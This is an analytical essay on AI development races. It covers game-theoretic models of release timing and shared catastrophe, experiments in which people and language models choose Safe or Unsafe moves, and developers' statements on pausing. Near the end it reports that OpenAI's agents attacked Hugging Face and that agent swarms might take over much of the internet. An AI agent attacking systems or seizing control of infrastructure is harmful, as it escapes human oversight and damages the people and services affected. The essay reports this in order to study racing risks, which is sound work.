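Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, tries to measure how far competition and harm to outsiders each distort the release date. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer-reviewed. In its model, longer development raises quality and reduces the harm from a release. In the main numerical example, the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. A developer without rivals would release at time 2.40, in the model's units, and the best date for society is 2.64. Under competition, the first release comes at 0.38. Competition causes about nine tenths of the gap between that date and the best one for society. A tax equal to the harm delays the first release only to 0.78.

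This split depends on the assumption that better systems are safer. A lone developer waits almost as long as society would like because customers want the same improvements that reduce the harm. If greater capability made a system more dangerous, the date a lone developer chose could be much further from the best date for society.

Two other conclusions do not follow from the paper's equations. Qi claims that both developers release together at 0.38, and cites a cluster of four frontier releases in November 2025 as support. But releasing then for half the market is worth about 0.15 to a developer, while waiting until 2.40 for 30% of the market is worth about 0.21. The second developer would therefore wait, as the follower does in the standard model.

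Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period would backfire if developers had to stop improving a system once they submitted it for review, because they would submit it earlier and less finished. In the equations, however, the waiting period reduces the value of leading and following by the same proportion, so it does not change how the two compare. Developers would finish their systems at the same time as they would without the waiting period, but release them later.

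### People in a race

These models assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose between speed and safety. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

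The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

The table shows expected earnings when each player sticks to one choice throughout, and what participants actually did from the second round on.

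| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that it would. The data also did not support their prediction that participants' attitudes to risk would influence their choices.

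The rules help explain the first result. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that round carries a 10% risk even in the 90% group, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99.4. A player who foresees this has a reason to choose Unsafe too, much as the firms in the standard model kept choosing earlier dates than each other.

Participants chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

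A rival's behaviour predicted Unsafe choices much better. In one version of the analysis, participants had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely statistically significant, and one version of the analysis did not confirm it. When participants had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were further ahead seemed to choose it more often. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

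### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%, closest to GPT-5.4-nano's, but no model reproduced the variety of human play. Most models repeated a few patterns, while people ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe.

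It is unclear whether the models' choices reflected an understanding of the game. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race in only 37% of cases and the expected payoff in 17%. The larger models may do better, but a model can choose Safe because of the word itself, and the researchers describe their findings as exploratory.

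In races with three to five players, small changes in the instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. When the instructions didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When they described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe in 63% of rounds when leading and 50% when last. If a company used such a model to advise it on a release, the advice could depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the company's position in the race.

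In both experiments, the setback falls only on the winner. Somebody who plays Safe for nine rounds against an always-Unsafe rival keeps 5.4 units even if the rival then loses everything. The experiments therefore test whether a risk to oneself deters people and models from hurrying. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real safety failures often harm others too, but neither experiment included a race where one player's accident could wipe out both.

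## If a catastrophe would hit every competitor, does its size still deter?

Tan (December 2025, revised May 2026) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the race to be first. One might expect a larger loss to make every developer more careful, because a shared catastrophe harms all competitors, including those that held back, and so gives each developer more to lose than the players in those experiments had.

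### How the loss drops out

Tan's players are two states racing to deploy AGI, but the algebra is the same for two companies. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe, and the leader collects a prize worth V. (In earlier sections p stood for the preemption threshold.) With probability 1 − p the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, leading is worth

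pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and following is worth

−(1 − p)D.

The follower expects the same loss from a catastrophe as the leader, (1 − p)D, even though it has deployed nothing. This term cancels when we set the two values equal, which leaves pV = I and a preemption threshold of V = I/p. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A developer that compares only these two positions makes the same choice however large D is.

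Two other thresholds do depend on D. Leading has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/p, the private break-even point. Someone maximizing the competitors' combined payoff would count the loss twice, once for each competitor, and deploy only if V is above (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p, the joint optimum. The table uses p = 0.8 and I = 10.

| Threshold for the prize V | D = 1,000 | D = 2,000 |
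|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Private break-even | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| Joint optimum | 512.5 | 1,012.5 |

Tan calls the range between preemption and private break-even the "suicide region". At D = 1,000 it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. At V = 100, leading is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and following is worth −200, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy would rather deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Doubling D doubles the width of the region, from 250 to 500. The joint optimum counts only the two competitors' payoffs, so the best threshold for the world would be higher still.

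The paper contains two slips in its algebra, neither of which affects the cancellation itself. It defines the width of the suicide region as the preemption threshold minus the break-even point, which gives a negative number. The width is the break-even point minus the preemption threshold. The paper's condition for the region to exist also includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. If the follower gets a share S of the prize, with S below one half, the correct condition is

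(1 − p)D > SI/(1 − 2S).

With no share for the follower, any chance of a shared loss creates a suicide region. At S = 0.4 the expected loss has to exceed 20, and in the example it is 200. (S differs from the k of earlier sections, because Tan's follower receives its share without paying to enter the market.)

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the leader alone liable for twice the cost of global ruin (2D, here 2,000) if its system proves unsafe, which raises the preemption threshold to the joint optimum of 512.5. Nobody could pay that much, or collect it after such a catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers post what capital they can in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The second remedy is to share the prize. In this example, giving the follower about 49% has the same effect as the liability, but a 40% share raises the threshold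 only to 62.5, so the split has to be nearly equal to help much.

### A developer that thinks itself safer

Suppose a developer puts its own risk of causing a catastrophe at 20% and its rival's at 30%. Its expected loss is then 200 if it leads and 300 if it follows, so the loss no longer cancels out. The difference of 100, which is D multiplied by the difference in risk, gives the developer a reason to lead. Tan calls this difference the saviour premium.

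In this example, a difference of just one percentage point is worth 10, which covers the cost of investing. With a larger difference, the developer would deploy a system that earned it nothing, just to keep its rival from going first. Doubling D doubles the premium, so a larger catastrophe gives this developer more reason to hurry.

Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of AI companies. In Tan's account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to misguided competitors. But two developers cannot each be safer than the other. If both systems really carry a 20% risk and each developer thinks the other's carries 30%, both rush to prevent an extra risk that does not exist.

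The saviour premium also depends on the rival deploying if the developer holds back. A developer that really knows how to cut the risk from 30% to 20% might instead share its method with the rival. That would save the developer 100 as a follower, the same amount as the premium, without anyone having to deploy early.

### When holding back lowers the risk

Whether the loss cancels depends on how much difference one developer's choice makes to the danger. Let a be the probability of a catastrophe if a developer leads, and b the probability if it holds back. With no prize for the follower, the gain from leading is

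(1 − a)V − I − (a − b)D.

Tan's cancellation is the special case where a = b, and the saviour premium appears when b is larger than a. When b is smaller than a, the loss discourages a developer from leading, and a larger loss discourages it more. The next table shows the lowest prize at which a developer would lead when a is 20%.

| Risk b if the developer holds back | Threshold at D = 1,000 | Threshold at D = 2,000 |
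|---|---|---|
| 0% | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10% | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 15% | 75 | 137.5 |
| 19% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 21% | 0 | Leads at any prize |

Only the row for 20% is the same in both columns. At V = 100 and D = 1,000, a gap of 7 percentage points between a and b is enough to reverse the choice. The gap needed falls to 3.5 points at D = 2,000 and 0.7 points at D = 10,000. The worse the catastrophe, the more closely the two risks have to match for its size to be irrelevant. I think this is the main weakness of the result as a description of AI developers, who can hardly know these probabilities to within a percentage point.

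b might be below a because the rival may not deploy at all. If the rival is just as dangerous but has only a 65% chance of deploying, b is 13%, which leaves exactly the gap of 7 points. The rival may also deploy later, after more safety work. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with research time. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, a rival that deploys two years from now brings a risk of 12.8%, so holding back is slightly better than leading today.

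*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason, which is that a country that races gives up some safety for speed and makes its opponents more likely to race too. Both effects raise a relative to b. Their size is an empirical question, and a developer that wants to race has a motive to believe they are small.

Much also depends on whether two systems are more dangerous than one. If the rival will deploy regardless and each system carries an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, deploying a second system raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. Those 16 extra percentage points easily outweigh a prize of 100. If both systems would fail for the same reason, the second adds no risk and Tan's cancellation holds.

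Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a danger common to both sides in the Second World War. In 1942, American physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a project leader, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. His reasoning treats b as zero, as if American restraint would remove the danger. But a German explosion would have carried the same risk, so if a German bomb had been certain, American restraint would not have prevented the catastrophe. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later reported that Hitler also disliked this risk, and Polborn notes that such concerns contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. The true b was therefore probably lower than the Americans could have known.

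The cancellation also applies only to the choice of whether to lead. A developer that has decided to lead still has to choose how much to spend on safety. At V = 100, each extra percentage point of safety raises the value of leading by (100 + 1,000)/100 = 11, which is more than the whole investment cost, and a larger D raises it further. A leader would therefore spend heavily on safety measures that don't delay it, but neglect those that would let its rival get ahead.

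### Against a rival that waits

Tan's comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. At V = 100, in the middle of the suicide region, a developer that deploys while its rival waits expects a payoff of −130. If it waits too, it gets 0, at least for the moment, so waiting is the best reply to waiting.

Deploying is also the best reply to a rival that is about to deploy, since −130 is better than −200, so each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race even if it were sure the other would not. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma if states put their survival first, because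 the race could end in war or in loss of control over the system.

The formula for a and b gives the amount of trust needed. If the rival's system is equally dangerous, b is 20% of the probability that the rival deploys after the developer has held back.

| Prize V | Value of deploying against a waiting rival, D = 1,000 | Deploys if the rival is at least this likely to, D = 1,000 | The same, D = 2,000 |
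|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −170 | 85% | 93% |
| 100 | −130 | 65% | 83% |
| 200 | −50 | 25% | 63% |
| 250 | −10 | 5% | 53% |

The size of the loss, D, matters in every row. At V = 200 and D = 1,000, a developer deploys if it sees a one-in-four chance that its rival will deploy. When D is 2,000, it holds back until it thinks the rival is more likely than not to deploy. Near the break-even point, almost any suspicion that the rival will deploy is enough to make the developer deploy too.

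Parts of Tan's paper fit this reading. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which holding back preserves the peace, so a worse war deters more strongly. This is the case b = 0, where Tan's threshold equals the private break-even point. Tan also writes that reliable monitoring could calm the race for a while. A developer that can confirm its rival won't be able to deploy for some time can ignore the preemption threshold and wait for break-even. So Tan accepts that the loss matters again when the rival cannot move, but expects a sprint once both sides are close to being able to deploy.

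### Does the waiting unravel?

Two developers that wait at V = 100 may still expect the prize to grow. Suppose both know that V will pass 262.5, above which deploying is better than waiting even against a rival that would have waited forever. At V = 260, a developer that leads expects to lose only 2, while one that comes second expects to lose 200, so it deploys at 260. Its rival anticipates this and plans to deploy at 255, where the leader expects to lose 6. As in the standard model, the undercutting continues until leading is no better than following, which here happens at V = 12.5.

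Randomness in V does not prevent this. If V is at 260 and has no drift, it has a 99% chance of reaching 262.5, and each further step of the argument compares two levels that are just as close together. In strict logic, even a modest chance that the prize eventually grows large enough rules out waiting at 100.

The argument doesn't apply if both sides are sure that the prize will stay below 262.5. They can then wait indefinitely, though each would still rush if it expected the other to. The size of the catastrophe has a large effect here, because doubling D from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the threshold to 512.5. If the prize is certain to peak at 400, both sides can keep waiting at the higher D but not at the lower one.

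With V fixed at 100, deploying alone becomes worthwhile once safety research has cut the risk of a catastrophe to about 8%. Developers who expect the risk to fall that far have a reason to preempt each other before it does. If both could wait until the risk was 2%, leading would be worth 68 and following −20, compared with −130 and −200 today. The prospect of lower risk makes waiting more valuable, but it doesn't make waiting more stable as long as either developer can deploy a moment before the other.

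Tan's three thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so the growth and volatility of V don't affect them. Tan acknowledges this and leaves valuing the option to later research. With the interest rate, growth and volatility from the first section, a developer without a rival would wait for a prize of 525, twice the break-even prize of 262.5, if the risk stayed at 20%, and the joint optimum would rise to 1,025. The preemption threshold would stay at 12.5 because Tan's follower has no later investment to time. Including the option's value would therefore make the loss from racing look larger than it does in Tan's paper.

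Real developers may not be able to undercut each other in such small steps. At V = 100, holding back benefits a developer if its rival needs more than about two years to get ready and the risk falls by a fifth each year. A rival may also notice a developer's preparations and respond. Fudenberg and Koh use this kind of response to derive equilibria in which both firms hold back.

### Two countries and a loss that can deter

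The size of the catastrophe matters much more in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff of B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the careful country develops it with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

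Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerated | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both of the country's options and cancels, just as D does for Tan. Accelerating gains 16 whatever the size of the catastrophe. If the rival is careful, c appears only in the accelerated option, and accelerating gains 16 − c. In general, restraint by both countries is stable when

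c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Below that level, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. Above it, the game is a coordination game. Both countries are better off if both are careful, but joint acceleration is still an equilibrium. A large loss therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A country unsure of its rival can weight the two columns by their probabilities. At c = 30, it should be careful if it thinks the rival is at least 53% likely to be careful. At c = 1,000, a 1.6% chance is enough. The size of the loss therefore strongly affects the choice, but only because the rival might be careful.

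Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk. Suppose instead that one puts c at 1,000 and the other at 10. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, because 10 is less than 16. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, despite its higher estimate. Deterrence then depends on the lower of the two estimates.

The cancellation depends even more on another assumption, that the cost c falls on both countries whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country develops AGI first. This makes sense if the race itself is the danger, for instance because it might start a war, but less sense if the danger is a hastily built system. In that case, a careful country facing a racing rival would avert the catastrophe whenever it won, which is 30% of the time here. Accelerating would then gain 16 − 0.3c, so the country should be careful even against a racing rival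 if c is above about 53.

The report also has a version in which the countries choose a pace every round until AGI arrives, and each round before then brings some return from ordinary AI products. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 2 more per round than it would if both were careful. If the countries commit to one pace for good, the loss needed to make restraint stable rises from 16 to 34, because the accelerating country can expect nine rounds of extra income before AGI arrives. Large profits from intermediate models can therefore sustain a race even when the final prize alone would not.

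The requirement is much weaker if the countries can react to each other. Suppose both are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The country that accelerates first has better odds for only one round, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round. If the countries gain no more per round from both accelerating than from both being careful, restraint is stable for any c above 3.4. But each country has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification and both governments knowing that they agree about the danger.

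They list several ways reality could differ from their model. A second mover might gain by copying the first. Minor accidents might cause a public backlash that slows the country that is racing. Two racing countries might also be more dangerous than one, in which case part of the loss would still deter a country whose rival is racing. But if speed had little to do with danger, a country would gain little safety by being careful, and the case for restraint would weaken.

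### Where the loss counts for one player only

Polborn's 2025 model also makes the outcome depend on the least worried side. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI system may do on its own. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the contest for the prize. But if any player loosens its limits past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the player with the loosest limits.

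A player with tighter limits than another player cannot lower the risk by being careful. The possible loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it loosens its limits to match the loosest player's. Loosening them further would raise the risk, so beyond that point the loss counts in full. As a result, all players end up with the same limits, even if some fear the catastrophe much more than others do. Only the player that cares most about winning determines which limits can last.

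The gain from loosening depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose there are two players, the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, and a technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time. The safest stable outcome then carries a 6.7% risk if the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and a 3.5% risk if it is twenty times as bad. If a 10% advantage wins 95% of the time instead, those risks rise to 42% and 27%. A worse catastrophe therefore still deters when a small advantage is very decisive, but the risk can remain high.

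Those are the best outcomes the model allows. The worst outcome, in which every player removes all limits, is also always an equilibrium. If a rival has dropped all its limits, keeping one's own reduces the chance of winning and protects nobody, so the size of the loss is irrelevant. Polborn argues that players may settle on the best outcome instead, and certainly would if they moved one after another. I am less confident that developers would do so when they cannot see each other's internal limits.

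Polborn also finds that more players make the best outcome safer, because one player's small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals. The effect seems real, but it is weaker than the paper's formula implies, because the formula considers only very small changes in a player's limits. For ten players, with the same contest and preferences as in the 6.7% case, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. At that level, a player would gain by making its technology twice as strong, even though that doubles the risk. By my calculation, the lowest risk that can last is about 3.5%.

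*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

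The loss partly cancels in this model. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. The loss still affects how a firm divides its resources, because its own safety work reduces the risk if it reaches AGI first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to caution, because its competitors then slow down too. In that case holding back lowers the risk, and b is smaller than a.

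The two papers reach different conclusions about the number of competitors because their firms compete in different ways. In the 2025 model, loosening limits uses no resources and only the player with the loosest limits matters, so more competitors make a small advantage less useful. In the 2026 model, firms gain speed by using resources they could have spent on safety, and more competitors leave each firm with fewer resources to divide between the two. AI developers make both kinds of choice. An extra competitor could therefore make them more cautious about how much freedom they give their systems, while leaving them less time and money to test those systems.

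## When would rivals who face the same catastrophe stop?

In most of the previous section's models, a developer chooses whether to move first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that are already advancing their technology would stop for good. The firms are identical and move at the same speed. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

While at least one firm is advancing, a catastrophe may occur. The hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. If both firms stop before one occurs, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

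### The stopping rule

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, the firm earns a profit of 1 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Stopping now is then worth 10. If another month of development would raise profit by 2% but carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, the firm would gain about 0.2 from the higher profit and lose about 0.1 on average from the risk, so it continues. It stops once the risk of catastrophe from another month's work is at least as large as the percentage increase in profit.

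In symbols, let π be the firm's profit, r the interest rate, λ the hazard, and g the proportional rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit. Stopping is worth π/r. If the firm continues for a short time dt, it earns π dt and then holds a position worth (1 + g dt)π/r. It discounts that position by r dt and loses it to a catastrophe with probability λ dt. Leaving out terms in dt², continuing is worth

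π/r + (g − λ)(π/r) dt.

The firm therefore continues as long as g is greater than λ. The interest rate doesn't affect this condition because the profit earned during dt exactly offsets the discounting.

The same rule gives an upper bound when both firms are still advancing, provided each sees at once when the other stops. The bound is the technology level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. Suppose both firms have reached it and one stops. The other then stops too, because more technology would add less to its profit than to its risk. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes beyond the bound in any equilibrium.

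A firm whose rival has stopped would gain by carrying on at any level below the upper bound. The lower bound is the level a firm would reach if its rival stayed at the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm to stop reaches at least the lower bound.

They also describe the upper bound as the choice of a firm that mistakenly believes, at each step, that its rival is about to stop. The firm expects the next step to win customers, but the rival takes the same step and neither wins any.

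### How far rivalry carries the technology

In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. A firm with technology x, facing a rival with technology y, gets the share

e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The contest weight γ measures how much a lead matters. At γ = 0, each firm always has half the market. At γ = 1, a firm that is one unit ahead has 73%. The amount a firm earns from a given share grows at a rate of 0.3 as its own technology improves. When the firms are level, the proportional gain from a firm's own progress is therefore 0.3 + γ/2. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Setting the gain equal to the hazard gives an upper bound of

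2.5 × ln((0.3 + γ/2)/0.2).

The table compares this with the level at which the firms would stop if they could make a binding commitment to stop together. In that case neither gains market share, so only the growth of 0.3 counts. The last column gives the chance that a catastrophe occurs before the firms reach the upper bound.

| Contest weight | Starting hazard | Firms bound to stop together | Lower bound | Upper bound | Chance of catastrophe by the upper bound |
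|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |

At a contest weight of 1, competing firms develop the technology more than three times as far as they would if they decided together. Both would be better off stopping at 1.01, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If one firm stopped there, the other would continue to about 2.34 and end up with 79% of the market.

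The lower bound falls between contest weights 1 and 2 because a firm that is far ahead in a steep contest already has nearly all the customers. The bounds allow different outcomes. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, one firm has the role of stopping first. With a starting hazard of 0.2, the firms stop together at the upper bound if the contest weight is below about 1.8. Above that, one stops earlier and the other continues for a while.

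Doubling the hazard halves the upper bound, from 3.47 to 1.73. The total chance of catastrophe also falls, from 78% to 63%, even though each unit of technology is more dangerous. So danger deters these firms, but if they could decide together it would deter them much more, and at a starting hazard of 0.4 they would never begin.

### Why the danger counts here

Tan's cancellation effect applies when a developer can't lower the shared risk by holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, a firm that stops at the upper bound changes the risk, because its rival sees the stop and responds. The risk if the firm holds back, written as b in the previous section, is zero here.

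If the rival would never stop, the hazard again cancels out of the firm's decision, because it is the same whatever the firm does. Stopping would still cost the firm profit, so it keeps racing however dangerous the technology is. Deterrence therefore depends on each firm being able to see the other stop and being confident that if it stops, the other will too.

### When a stop goes unnoticed

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random detection lag. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind during the lag and remains exposed to the danger because its rival is still advancing.

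In their example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 with its own technology and shrinks at 0.25 with its rival's. The hazard is constant at 1 and the interest rate is 0.1. If both could see each other perfectly, they would stop at once, because 1 is greater than 0.5. Measured in multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74. Stopping first pays only if the average detection lag is shorter than

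(1 − 0.5 + 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 15 units of time.

If the average lag is longer than 15, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever. Each firm expects the other to keep racing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so neither stops. There are also equilibria in which both stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one of them. If the average lag is shorter than 15, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium.

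A limit of 15 on the average lag looks very generous, since at a hazard of 1 the average race ends in catastrophe after one unit of time. At that limit, the news arrives before the catastrophe in only one case out of 16, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7. A more dangerous technology therefore allows a longer lag, so here too danger makes it easier for rivals to stop.

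Even with a shorter lag, the firms may not stop promptly. Each would like the other to stop first, because the second to stop gains some ground before it learns that the other has stopped. They may therefore go past the upper bound while each waits for the other. But both lose by waiting, at a rate that doesn't depend on the lag, while the advantage of stopping second shrinks as the lag does. When detection is fast, the expected overshoot is therefore at most roughly proportional to the lag.

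### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even after hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh allow for a "crazy" type of firm that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. The numbers are the same as in the previous example, in which rational firms would both like to stop immediately.

At low trust, both firms race until the catastrophe in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, two rational firms may stop together on a known date or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. At high trust, a rational firm can gain by stopping first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The boundaries between these levels of trust depend on the detection lag.

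| Average detection lag | Low trust: always race | Intermediate trust: either outcome | High trust: stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30.1% | Above 30.1% |
| 2 | Below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | Above 17.4% |
| 1 | Below 11.1% | None | Above 11.1% |
| 0.5 | Below 7.9% | None | Above 7.9% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. With an information lag of 4, they can stop together. With a lag of 2 or 1, they always race. With a lag of 0.5, a firm does better by stopping first. Better information therefore rules out a joint stop at first, but as it improves further, it makes stopping alone worthwhile.

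This happens because faster news has two effects. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can cheat by continuing until it sees that its rival has stopped. When news travels quickly, a firm loses little by checking first, so the agreement breaks down. But fast news also benefits a firm that stops without an agreement, because a rational rival will follow sooner. At middling speeds, news travels fast enough to break an agreement but too slowly for a firm to stop without one.

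The percentages in the table are low because the example uses extreme numbers that make racing forever worth very little. Even high trust doesn't make the outcome safe. At a lag of 2 and trust of 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4% of the time. But if the firms are right about that 50%, three out of four pairs include at least one firm that never stops, and all of those races end in catastrophe.

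### What developers said about stopping

Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both statements are consistent with a firm wanting to stop only if its rival stops. They were also easy to make, since neither man had to do anything unless everyone else did.

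In February, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the new version of the policy as a set of more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

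According to the new policy, if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that only the leading technology determines the hazard. A company that believes this and expects its rivals not to respond has no reason to stop alone. By June, Anthropic had made a slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. A commentator at Tech Trenches dismissed it in *Same Song, New Ticker* as a pledge the company would never have to keep.

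In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress, linking its proposal to an open letter from July. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He argued that slowing down by even a year or two would give researchers time to make such systems much safer.

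Anthropic committed only to the first of Amodei's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step requires other companies in democratic countries to accept common limits, and the third requires authoritarian governments to cooperate. Amodei said the evaluators were the key to verifying any promise about pace. In *Racing to Ruin*'s terms, they would shorten the detection lag. He also said that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

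Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk also backed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis expressed support too, while President Trump refused and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back. A developer had some grounds to doubt that all its competitors would ever stop.

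In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was then winning. A firm that is ahead gains from a general stop because it keeps its larger share of the market. Amodei's support for a common limit is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than a delay that affects only Anthropic.

### What developers did

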